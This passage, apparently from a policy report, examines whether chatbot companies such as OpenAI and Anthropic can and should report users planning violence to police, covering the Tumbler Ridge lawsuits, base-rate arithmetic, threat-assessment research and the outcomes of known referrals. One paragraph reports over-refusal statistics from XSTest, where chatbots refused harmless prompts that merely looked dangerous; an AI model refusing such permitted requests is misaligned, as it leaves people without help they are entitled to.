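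It is unclear how these precedents apply to chatbots. Miller (2026) wrote in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the Tumbler Ridge cases could let courts decide whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. Another judge could reasonably disagree, because people have a right to receive information as well as to publish it.

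The defence has little bearing on the decision not to call the police, because that decision did not depend on anything ChatGPT wrote. A duty to warn would compel a company to speak against its wishes, but US law already compels teachers and doctors to report child abuse.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason victims can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. According to Particle News, OpenAI invoked it in November 2025 against the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide. Press accounts of the Tumbler Ridge motion do not list it among the company's defences.

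Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for material that it helped to create, even in part. OpenAI would struggle to claim that protection for ChatGPT's answers, because its own model writes them. But users write the prompts, so the company could argue that Section 230 bars a claim over its failure to report them, because such a claim treats it as their publisher.

The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). A woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using the site to find women to rape, and failed to warn her. The court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because a warning would not have required the company to remove or edit anything a user had posted. It did not decide whether the company owed her a warning. The Tumbler Ridge families could therefore defeat a Section 230 defence and still lose if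 they cannot show a special relationship.

### The same facts in Canada

If Corley sends the cases to British Columbia, OpenAI will lose most of the protection of Section 230 and the First Amendment. But it might face much smaller awards, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. In HR Insider's *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy*, the lawyers Gavin Tighe and Stephen Thiele discuss the shooting in terms of the Canadian concepts of foreseeable harm and duty of care.

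Canadian courts decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care by considering whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship, and whether wider policy reasons weigh against a duty. Foreseeability is not enough when the defendant only failed to act. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party were not liable to a teenager injured on the road by a drunk guest. The court accepted that a duty can arise when a defendant invites people into a risk it has created, supervises someone vulnerable, or runs a business with responsibilities to the public.

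A bar can owe a duty to other road users because it profits from selling alcohol and can see when a customer is too drunk to drive. OpenAI also makes money from its service and can monitor how customers use it. But everyone knows that alcohol makes driving dangerous, whereas ChatGPT's effect on Van Rootselaar is still disputed. A British Columbia judge could plausibly decide either way.

Canadian law on confidentiality would give the families a better answer to OpenAI's argument about imminence. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a man's plan to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, although lawyer-client privilege would normally have protected what the man told him. The court looked for a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. It said that even a threat to kill someone in three years' time could count as imminent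 if it was detailed and chilling enough. On that reasoning, the eight months between the ban and the shooting would not by themselves rule out imminent danger. But the ruling only allowed the psychiatrist to speak, and did not establish that a therapist who stays silent must pay the victims.

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law also permits a report without requiring one. A company may disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the person whose information it disclosed is alive, the company must then tell them in writing without delay. British Columbia has a similar exception. Under these rules, OpenAI could not easily have blamed Canadian privacy law for not reporting a genuine emergency, but it might have had to tell Van Rootselaar about any report it made.

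### Rulings that could settle the question

Corley has to decide where the Tumbler Ridge cases should be heard. If she sends them to British Columbia, she may never rule on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. If she keeps them, she may still have to choose between California's negligence law and the province's before deciding whether to dismiss the claims.

A decision by Corley that California law imposes a duty would be a major victory for the families, but it would not bind California's courts. A federal judge applying state law has to predict what the state's highest court would do. The Ninth Circuit could later ask the California Supreme Court to answer the question. That court's answer would settle the law in the state where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. A jury would still have to decide whether OpenAI had been careless in June 2025 and whether a call to the RCMP would have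 prevented the shooting.

A ruling in the widow's case would concern Florida law. Only the US Supreme Court could settle nationally how the First Amendment and Section 230 apply to chatbots. Neither ruling would create a duty to warn in a state that did not already have one.

The parties could also settle before a court rules, which would leave the question open. Tarasoff's parents settled, but only after the California Supreme Court had ruled.

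## Whether a plan can be told from talk

Even if a court ruled that OpenAI had a duty to warn, its reviewers would still have to work out which users to report. OpenAI says people write to ChatGPT about violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". The dangerous users are a tiny minority, and some of them write much the same things as everybody else.

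### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of users who are planning an attack. If it is very low, even an accurate test will be wrong about most of the people it flags. The figures in the next example are invented, because the real ones are secret or unknown.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users in a year, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier correctly flags 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about a million people. Even with that low error rate, only about one flagged user in 11,000 is planning an attack.

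Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. They keep 81 of the 90 real cases and dismiss all but 200 of the million harmless ones. The company reports 281 people to the police, and 81 of them, or 29%, are planning violence. The other 200 are false positives, people who are not going to attack anyone. The police never hear about 19 of the 100 planners, because the classifier missed ten and the reviewers dismissed nine.

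The ratio of right to wrong reports comes from multiplying three numbers on each side:

Right reports: 100 planners × 90% flagged × 90% kept = 81

Wrong reports: 1 billion others × 0.1% flagged × 0.02% kept = 200

A tenfold drop in the number of planners reduces accuracy as much as a tenfold rise in the classifier's false positives, because the figures are multiplied together. Each row below changes one figure and keeps the others, including the reviewers' percentages, the same.

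| Change to the invented figures | Right reports | False positives | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| 10 users are planning an attack | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 1,000 users are planning an attack | 810 | 200 | 80% |
| Classifier catches only half the planners | 45 | 200 | 18% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 1% of other users | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of other users | 81 | 20 | 80% |
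| Reviewers wrongly keep 1,000 harmless cases | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |

If a company makes the classifier less sensitive, it gets fewer false flags but misses more planners. Suppose false flags fall to 0.01% and the classifier catches only 60 of the 100 planners. The reviewers would then report 54 planners and 20 harmless people, so 73% of reports would be right. A company that measured only the share of its reports that were right would count this as an improvement, even though 46 planners would go unreported, compared with 19 before.

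An error rate per message leads to false flags on many more people than the same rate per user. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, someone who sent 500 harmless messages in a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent. Hundreds of millions of people could then have a flag on their accounts.

The result depends most of all on what counts as an attack. One hundred planners in a billion users might be a reasonable guess for mass shootings, but it is far too low for serious violence in general. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 intentional killings worldwide in 2021, or nearly six per 100,000 people. At that rate, a billion people would commit more than 50,000 killings a year. Most killers don't plan the crime with a chatbot, and ChatGPT's users may be less violent than average, but the number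 of users planning to hurt a partner, relative or colleague could easily be in the thousands. With 10,000 planners and the same error rates, 98% of reports would be right.

OpenAI's threshold covers harm to any other person, so its referrals include cases like that of Darren Zhou, the Florida man who threatened an ex-girlfriend. The company could therefore be right in most of its referrals and still be bad at finding people like Van Rootselaar.

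Both sides can use the invented example. A police visit can do harm, but many people would accept 200 mistaken reports if the police also learned of 81 people planning to kill. Privacy advocates can point out that the company's staff first had to read the chats of a million harmless people.

### The numbers OpenAI has not published

Nobody knows how many ChatGPT users are planning an attack. OpenAI should know, at least roughly, how many users its classifiers flag and what share of the flags its reviewers dismiss, but it has published neither figure. Rijo pointed out that it also did not say how many of its 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 concerned threats to specific people. Without outcomes, it is impossible to tell from the total whether five of those referrals were correct or 190.

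OpenAI has been more open about suicide. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that because such conversations are rare, a small change in how it measured them could greatly change the estimate. Plans to attack other people are probably much rarer, so an estimate for violence would be less reliable, but OpenAI could still publish a range.

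### What threat assessors look for

Professional threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Most people who make threats never act on them. Many attackers also make no threat beforehand. In the 1990s Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent public figures in the United States since 1949, and found that fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police.

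Assessors therefore look for other signs. They ask whether a person has a grievance, such as Martin's belief that he lost his job because of his supervisor, and whether the person has come to see violence as the answer to it. They find out whether he can get a weapon and look for preparation, such as buying ammunition, visiting the place or giving away possessions. They also ask whether he has told anyone what he means to do, which they call leakage. It can be a boast to a friend, a hint in a school essay or a post online.

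The FBI's main study of these signs is *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States Between 2000 and 2013* (2018), by James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun. An active shooter is someone trying to kill people with a gun in a populated place. The FBI had earlier identified 160 such attacks, and the researchers selected 63 attackers whose police files held enough detail about their lives. They recorded what each one had done before the attack and who had noticed.

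About four in five of the 63 attackers had a grievance that the researchers could identify. More than three-quarters had spent at least a week planning, and 46% had spent at least a week on practical preparations. On average, other people had noticed between four and five kinds of worrying behaviour in each attacker. Overall, 56% had revealed an intention to commit violence, including 88% of those aged 17 or under and 51% of adults.

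The long planning periods are encouraging for supporters of reporting, because they leave time for a person to notice and call the police. The leakage figures are less encouraging, because even a company that recognised every declared plan would miss the attackers who never declared one. In a 2021 study of 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, Jillian Peterson and colleagues found an even lower rate of leakage, with just under half having told someone of their plans.

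The US Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces: 2016–2020* (2023) covers a later period and more weapons. It examines 173 attacks, by 180 people, in which at least three people were hurt or killed. Half the attacks arose from a grievance, and about three-quarters of the attackers had behaved in ways that worried others. About 93% of them had faced a serious difficulty in the previous five years, such as divorce, illness or job loss.

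Most adults could probably name a serious difficulty from the past five years too. Both studies measured what share of attackers had a grievance. An OpenAI reviewer reading Martin's chats needs to know what share of people with a grievance go on to attack, and the studies can't show that because they looked only at people who had attacked.

In a 2018 study, Dewey Cornell and colleagues examined 1,865 threats that students made in Virginia's public schools, where state law requires every school to have a threat assessment team. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about twelve times as high when the team had classified it as serious. Teams were much more likely to treat a threat as serious if the student had a weapon. This is good evidence that trained people can tell many plans from talk. But the Virginia teams had more to go on than an OpenAI reviewer, who has only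 an account and its messages. They worked in the student's own school and could interview the student, call the parents and ask a teacher what had happened that week.

### What a chat log can show

A chat log is probably best at showing a grievance. Someone who complains to ChatGPT about the same supervisor for five weeks leaves a dated record of how their anger grew, which few friends could reconstruct. Reviewers can also see when the person began to ask about past attacks, and whether they later asked about a specific building.

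Reviewers know only what the user tells them about weapons. Martin wrote that he had a gun, but he may have been lying, or he may have owned it for years for hunting. The police sometimes know whether a user has a gun, as they did in Tumbler Ridge, and a relative may know too.

A chat log shows only part of a user's preparation. It may include a question about how many people work in the evening, but it would not show him buying ammunition or driving past the warehouse. The FBI researchers found that people noticed attackers' worrying behaviour through what the attackers said in 95% of cases and through what they did in 86%. Writing revealed it in 27% of cases and online behaviour in 16%. Those attacks took place before 2014, and today's attackers surely leave more evidence online, but much of what alarmed families and colleagues would never appear in a chat.

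It is unclear whether telling a chatbot counts as leakage. The research concerns people who told friends, relatives, classmates or the public, some of whom may have wanted to be stopped. A user who confides in ChatGPT may expect no one to read it. The statement could therefore be more honest than a boast to friends, or it could be idle fantasy, since the user doesn't risk anyone's disapproval. Researchers would need the logs of many more users, including users who never attacked anyone, to learn how much more likely an attack is when a user has made such a statement.

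Reviewers also rarely learn about things that make violence less likely. A threat assessor would want to know that Martin's sister had taken the gun home with her, or that he started a new job on Monday, but he has no particular reason to tell ChatGPT either.

### Fiction, anger and jokes

OpenAI says that the line between benign and harmful uses "can be subtle" and that it pays special attention to requests that could be either legitimate or dangerous. Three kinds of harmless writing cause most of the difficulty.

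#### Fiction

Martin's crime novel has a grievance, a gun and an evening shift, because a convincing novel about a warehouse shooting needs all three. A reviewer could look for details the story does not need. If the supervisor in the book has the real supervisor's name and address, or Martin asks who will be at work this Thursday, it is less likely that he is only writing a novel, although writers do put real people and places into first drafts.

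Violent writing is a weak sign that someone is planning an attack. The *Safe School Initiative* (2002), a study by the Secret Service and US Department of Education of 41 students who had attacked their schools, found that 15 had shown an interest in violence in their own essays, poems or journals. Reporting every teenager who writes about killing would have missed the other 26 and included many who just like horror.

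A user who asks for fiction may still be dangerous. If Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked for stories in which she was the shooter, as Mark Stacey alleges, the repetition and her role should have concerned a reviewer more than any single scene.

The chatbot's replies also help show whether a user is planning violence. In the Brazilian case that OpenAI cites as a success, Rijo writes, police allege that a 36-year-old farmer talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, aged eight, and attacking officers. The man's lawyer denies his guilt. In any such case, the user may have volunteered a plan or may have been continuing a scene the chatbot had set up. Only the chatbot's replies would show which, and the lawyer says investigators did not receive them.

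#### Anger

Thoughts of killing are common. In 1993 the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets reported that well over half of the American university students they surveyed had fantasised about killing someone. Presumably few of them went on to kill anyone. If one in a hundred users typed such a thought into a chatbot, a service with a billion users would receive ten million of these messages.

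Angry people also exaggerate, and they calm down. A reviewer who reads Martin's late-night message the next morning can check whether he has gone back to his job applications. If he has instead asked again about the evening shift, the reviewer has more reason to worry. Waiting helps with most users but is dangerous with the few who are about to act. Ikner asked all of his most alarming questions within a few hours.

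#### Jokes

In January 2010 Paul Chambers, an Englishman whose flight was at risk from snow, joked on Twitter that he would blow Robin Hood Airport "sky high" unless it reopened in time. An airport manager came across the message days later. The airport's security staff judged it not to be a credible threat, but their procedure required them to pass it on, and the police arrested Chambers. A court convicted him of sending a menacing message. He had lost his job by the time the High Court in London quashed the conviction in 2012.

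Everyone who first assessed the tweet read it correctly, but the rule required them to pass it on regardless. Chatbot reviewers have a harder job than the airport did, because a joke usually depends on an audience that shares it, and when someone jokes with a chatbot, there is no friend whom reviewers could ask what the user meant.

### How well software detects intent

Language models now handle figures of speech far better than older filters did. In *XSTest* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave chatbots 250 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, and OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6%. Both models date from 2023, and current ones should make fewer such mistakes. But a novelist and a gunman could type the same sentence, and understanding it better won't help a model tell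 them apart.

OpenAI's published tests mostly concern how ChatGPT replies. OpenAI reported that giving the chatbot short safety summaries of important context from earlier chats improved its safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The test used GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. This is good evidence that such context can help the chatbot respond better. It does not show how many of the users were dangerous, because the same cautious reply can suit both a novelist and a killer.

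In the same work, evaluators gave the summaries more than 4,000 ratings, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A small factual error in a summary might only make ChatGPT a little too careful. But if reviewers used similar summaries to decide whether to alert police, an error about who owned a gun or whom the user had named could mislead the police.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that effective safeguards against violence require "solving novel problems in recognizing risk". One such problem is the shortage of examples. A spam filter learns from millions of messages that people have marked as spam. A classifier for planned attacks would ideally learn from the chats of people who went on to attack, but very few such chats exist. Developers can instead have people label messages they find alarming, but the classifier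 then learns what alarms the labellers.

Yair Neuman and colleagues faced this shortage in *Profiling School Shooters* (2015). They used software to compare texts by six school shooters with 6,056 texts by other men, and found more signs of narcissism, humiliation and revenge in the shooters' writing. The study had about a thousand comparison texts for each shooter, whereas the invented example above has ten million harmless users for each planner. A method that worked well in the study could therefore still flag far too many harmless users.

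Studies that check predictions against real violence are more common in hospitals. Vincent Menger and colleagues (2019) trained software on clinical notes from two Dutch psychiatric institutions to predict which inpatients would become violent. Given one patient who became violent and one who did not, the software ranked the violent patient higher about 80% of the time at one institution and 76% at the other. When the researchers tested each institution's software on the other's patients, the figures fell to between 64% and 72%. Nurses and doctors observed these patients daily, so a classifier for ChatGPT would have less information to work with. It would also have to be much more accurate, because violence is far rarer among chatbot users than it was among these patients.

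### Evidence from schools

For years, American schools have used software to search students' writing for signs of danger. This is the closest thing to a trial of chat monitoring. Gaggle, one of the best-known providers, scans what students write on school accounts and devices. Its staff check flagged material before alerting the school, much as OpenAI's reviewers check flagged chats.

In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records of Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence, Kansas. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

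Roughly a third of the alerts were therefore worth having, close to the 29% in the invented example. The share was this high because Gaggle looks for self-harm, bullying, drugs and nudity as well as violence, and these are common among teenagers. If a system with the same error rates searched only for planned shootings, which are far rarer, nearly all its alerts would be false.

The same reporting described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with a crude joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. The software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother said the rest of the conversation made it obvious that this was a joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have used the alert as a chance to teach her.

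Schools are better placed than chatbot companies to act on an alert, because they know who the student is and a counsellor can speak to her within the hour. But evidence that their monitoring software prevents deaths is thin. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 2023 that nobody had comprehensively studied how such programs affect youth suicide, the danger schools most often buy them to detect. School officials tell some convincing stories of students whom an alert helped, but without a comparison group they can't show how many would have found help anyway.

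### The people who read the chats

The invented example depends on somebody reading a million flagged chats. At five minutes each, that is about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for around 50 people. If a million flags arrived every week, the company would need about 2,400 reviewers. OpenAI has not said how many chats its systems flag, so outsiders cannot work out how many reviewers it needs.

OpenAI does not appear to have had enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center describes an overstretched team with millions of ChatGPT messages to go through. Sarah, who did this work, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* reproduces a passage from August 2025 in which OpenAI described the reviewers of planned violence as "trained on our usage policies".

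That training may matter as much as the team's size. Someone who knows the usage policies well can say whether Martin has broken a rule, but judging whether he is likely to shoot anybody requires threat assessment. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases, but a reviewer has to recognise that a case is difficult before an expert sees it.

An overloaded team may read the most explicit messages first, so it sees jokes and outbursts before a quiet series of practical questions. It may dismiss an ambiguous chat after a minute, or reach it days late. Managers may then make the classifier less sensitive to shorten the queue, and any planners it then misses will not appear in any record of errors.

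The team can also miss warning signs it isn't looking for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when disturbing conversations began to spread among users, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Ikner made suicidal statements to ChatGPT over many months before April 2025. If nobody was searching for such statements then, that would help explain why no reviewer seems to have read his chats.

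More reviewers would shorten the queue, but they might still disagree with one another. The OpenAI employees who discussed Van Rootselaar in 2025 disagreed about the same messages. For its October 2025 post, OpenAI asked mental health clinicians to rate ChatGPT's replies to distressed users, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. There is little reason to expect reviewers to agree more often, since they have to predict what a stranger will do rather than rate a reply they can read.

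### Data that would settle the dispute

The number of chats at each step of review, from first flag to referral, would show how many people's privacy the search affects, but not whether the referrals were right. To show that, OpenAI would need to learn from the police what they found and publish how many of the people it reported had a weapon and a target, how many had made other preparations, how many were ill or in distress but not dangerous, and how many were writers or people joking. Police will not always be willing or able to answer, but even a sample would be informative.

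No one can observe what a person would have done without a police visit. If officers speak to a user and he never attacks anybody, they may have stopped him or he may never have meant it. The best available substitute is evidence that he had prepared for an attack. This measure would miss people who intended violence but whom OpenAI reported before they had bought or arranged anything, so a low figure would not show that few reported users intended violence.

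Missed attackers are harder to count. If 100 of a billion users were planning attacks, an auditor who read the unflagged chats of a million randomly chosen users would have only about a 10% chance of including even one planner. It would make more sense to start from known attacks. Each time police identify an attacker, the company could check whether that person had an account, whether its systems had flagged it, and how long before the attack. OpenAI already did part of this when it found accounts belonging to Van Rootselaar and, it believes, Ikner. Publishing the results every year for all serious attacks would give a first estimate of how many attackers chat monitoring can find.

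An independent test could measure how accurately reviewers judge such cases. Researchers would give threat assessors old files, some from people who later attacked and many from people who did not, without saying which were which. The results would show how often experts can tell the two groups apart from chats alone, and how much police or family information helps. Privacy law and the wishes of victims' families would complicate the test, though the researchers could work inside the company's secure systems.

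OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year at its current rate, and the outcomes of a random 200 would be enough to tell a process that is right 29% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. A result near 80% would weaken the claim that reviewers cannot recognise danger, and would suggest that OpenAI could safely report more of the doubtful cases. If only one or two in a hundred of the people referred had made any preparations, a law that lowered the threshold for reporting would mostly send the police to people like Martin the novelist.

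## Whether a report to police prevents an attack

Even if a company reports the right person, the report may not prevent an attack. To prevent one, police have to find the user, have legal grounds to act, and do something that changes what the user does next. In several known cases officers made an arrest within days of receiving a report, but it is much harder to tell whether those arrests prevented a killing.

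### Referrals that led to arrests

Darren Zhou, the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, was a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst. In *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, Berrien quotes what Zhou wrote about his ex-girlfriend, whom he had dated for six months: "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month." He also described places she often visited, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His eight years of probation came with two years of electronic monitoring.

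This is the best public example of a useful referral. Zhou had named a victim and a deadline. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out his threat by the end of the month, but the report exposed stalking that was already under way. The threat was also a serious warning sign. In 2003 Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared abused women whose partners had killed them with abused women who survived, and found that threats to kill had been far more common in the first group.

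Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that police in Brazil accused the farmer of planning to kill his son to avoid paying child support. According to a BBC account carried in Ukrainian by InternetUA (*Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина*, 2026), a cybercrime unit at the justice ministry passed OpenAI's information to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on 19 June. They had given the case priority because they thought he meant to kill the boy by 20 June.

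Officers searching his home found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. Brenno Andrade, who leads the state's cybercrime police, said the search had confirmed everything the company reported, which overstates the evidence. The noose suggests that the man might have gone on to kill himself, but the bottles prove little until a laboratory identifies their contents. In one message he claimed that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because the son was a child. If police can find that person, their testimony would be much better evidence of a real plan.

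The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son. He left custody after 54 days, and prosecutors had not charged him when the BBC published its account in September. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so it doesn't show that police had come to think him harmless. It also doesn't show that they saved the boy, though an AI-generated summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) already credits the arrest with the "prevention of potential harm".

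Anthropic's Florida referral concerned a 30-year-old woman in Lee County. According to the arrest report quoted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), she told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately. Twenty hours later she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had bought a new gun that day.

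Deputies detained her at home without incident, and prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September. The sheriff said she told deputies that she used AI like a diary. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the court had set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. Neither account mentions whether deputies found a gun, which would be some of the best evidence of how dangerous she was.

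She had written that she would act at once but had not attacked anyone in the days between her first message and the charge, so she may not have meant it literally. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have ignored her, because her second message suggested that she was getting angrier and now had a weapon.

The San Francisco case mainly shows how slow reporting can be. Anthropic took from Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning to report the user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, which would have left time for an attack that weekend. Anthropic had strong reason to take a threat to its own leader seriously, so the delay suggests that companies cannot yet count on reporting a user the same day.

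### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI said publicly that its 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo noted that the two examples it linked to were Zhou's case and the Brazilian farmer's. Those two cases, which OpenAI selected, are at most 1% of the quarter's referrals.

Both cases also mainly involved a threat to someone the user knew. Brazilian police think the farmer also discussed attacking schools and churches, but the case was urgent because of the danger to his son. The two cases are therefore better evidence that referrals can protect former partners and children than that they can stop a public mass shooting. Domestic killings are far more common, so preventing them could still be the greater benefit.

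The total would be more informative if it could be compared with an earlier one. If OpenAI had made 50 referrals in the last quarter of 2025, a rise to 200 might reflect the looser criteria it announced in February 2026, a larger team of reviewers, more users or more dangerous ones. If it had made 300, its critics would ask why it was reporting fewer people after Tumbler Ridge.

Knowing where the reported users live would also help. Only some US states let a court take guns from someone who has committed no crime but seems dangerous. After a report, police in those states might remove a rifle within a day, while police elsewhere might only talk to the user. Outside the United States, a report may pass through several agencies before it reaches anyone who can visit the user.

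### What police do with a report

A 2022 case shows the usual route a report takes inside the United States. Someone threatened a Florida middle school in an online game message, and a tip reached the FBI's National Threat Operations Center, which takes reports from the public. The FBI told the Lee County sheriff's office. Detectives traced the account to a 14-year-old boy, went to his home and arrested him, according to WINK News' *Teen arrested for threatening to conduct a shooting* (2022).

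A chatbot company can help police trace a user faster, because it may have the person's name, email address and payment details. But it knows little about the person's life offline. Police can check for a criminal record, earlier calls to the address and, in some places, registered guns. If the company's information and the police records are both worrying but inconclusive, together they may justify a search that neither would justify alone.

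Officers often begin with a welfare check, a visit to find out whether someone is safe. The person can usually refuse to talk to them or let them in. If officers visited Martin, the invented warehouse worker, he could show them the chapters of his crime novel and explain that he was angry when he wrote to ChatGPT. He could do the same even if he really planned to shoot his supervisor, so the visit might not reveal his intent.

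A school shooting in Georgia shows how such a visit can fail. In May 2023 the FBI received anonymous tips about online threats to attack a school, and deputies in Jackson County interviewed a 13-year-old boy and his father. The boy denied making the threats. His father said there were hunting guns in the house but his son could not use them unsupervised. The deputies found no grounds for an arrest and alerted local schools. In September 2024, prosecutors say, the boy killed four people at Apalachee High School with a rifle his father had given him for Christmas.

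If officers find a serious danger, the most direct response is to remove the person's guns. "Red flag" laws let a court order this for a limited time without a criminal conviction. In 2019 Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 cases in which Californians used such an order after someone had threatened a mass shooting. They found no sign that any of the threatened shootings took place later. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of similar people who kept their guns, and most of the 21 might never have attacked anyway.

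Officers can also take someone to a hospital for a psychiatric assessment, but the hospital may release them within days. In June 2021, police in New York State took a teenager for an evaluation after he wrote in a school project that he wanted to commit a murder-suicide. The hospital released him, and he later bought a rifle and killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo in May 2022.

#### Arrests for words

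A criminal charge can keep someone in custody for longer, and in Florida a threat can be enough to bring one. The law that prosecutors used against the Claude user makes it a felony to send a written threat to kill or injure someone "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). It also covers threats of a mass shooting, and the maximum penalty is 15 years in prison. Deputies in Lee County used the law to arrest at least two dozen children between the start of 2020 and December 2022.

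The woman's messages resembled a diary, except that Anthropic's staff could read them. The monitoring that led to the arrest might therefore also satisfy the law's requirement of another reader. She could answer that she did not expect anyone to see the messages. The US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. This would be hard to prove about someone who thought she was writing in private.

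A conviction would not show whether she had been about to attack, because the jury would only have to decide whether she had made an unlawful threat. Prosecutors would not need to prove that she had bought ammunition or visited the building. A sheriff can truthfully report an arrest, and a company can attribute it to a referral, even if nobody was ever in danger. If police or companies count every such arrest as a prevented attack, referrals will look more successful as police become more willing to arrest people for what they write.

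### How school tip lines perform

Tip lines for school violence offer better evidence than the few public chatbot cases. Students use these lines to report a worrying classmate, often anonymously, to staff who decide whether to tell the school or the police. Colorado set up one of the first statewide systems after two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999.

In 2024 Elyse Thulin and colleagues published a study of 18,039 tips sent to a school reporting system in one southeastern US state over four years. About a tenth of the tips concerned guns. According to its records, the system prevented six planned school attacks, about one for every 3,000 tips, and saved 109 students in an imminent suicidal crisis.

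The people who handled a tip judged whether they had prevented an attack, and they may have overcounted. But stopping even two real school shootings in four years would justify a lot of staff time. The low rate is also less alarming because most tips were about bullying, self-harm or drugs rather than shootings.

According to the tip line's records, it has saved many more lives from suicide than it has prevented attacks, yet OpenAI's policy has been not to refer self-harm cases to police, except for some teenagers. The company has a serious privacy reason for this policy, and a visit from a counsellor the student knows is usually better than one from an armed officer. Even so, OpenAI may be reporting only the kind of danger that tips have a weaker record of preventing.

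Tip lines work partly because the people who send tips often know the person they are reporting. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), a US Secret Service study, examined 67 plots against schools that were discovered before they were carried out. Friends and classmates were the most common source of warnings. They had often seen the plotter's behaviour and could answer questions about it, which OpenAI's reviewers cannot do. But a user may tell a chatbot things that no classmate has heard, so a company might report someone whom nobody would have reported to a tip line.

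A tip also can't prevent an attack if the agency that receives it fails to act. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns, had talked about killing people and might attack a school. Staff closed the matter without sending it to the local field office. Less than six weeks later, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The caller knew Cruz and had described the danger accurately. An agency could just as easily fail to act on a company's report about a stranger.

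### Tumbler Ridge: a call in June 2025

The RCMP already knew Van Rootselaar well. The day after the attack, Dwayne McDonald, who commands the force in British Columbia, told reporters that officers had visited the family home repeatedly over several years because of concerns about her mental health. They had taken her for an assessment more than once. They last visited in the spring of 2025, weeks or months before OpenAI banned her.

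About two years before the attack, officers had also seized guns from the home, but the lawful owner later successfully applied to have them returned. So by June 2025 police had dealt with both her mental health and the guns around her, but nobody has said police knew of any interest in mass killing. A report from OpenAI could have changed how they understood the earlier visits, because concern that a teenager might hurt herself calls for a different response from evidence that she is also thinking about shooting strangers.

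Canadian law gave the RCMP several ways to respond.

| Possible step | What it required | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the home | No formal legal test, but the family could refuse to talk | A conversation, and a chance to ask about guns |
| Take her to a doctor | An apparent mental disorder and behaviour likely to endanger her or others | Up to 48 hours in hospital on one medical certificate, and up to a month with a second |
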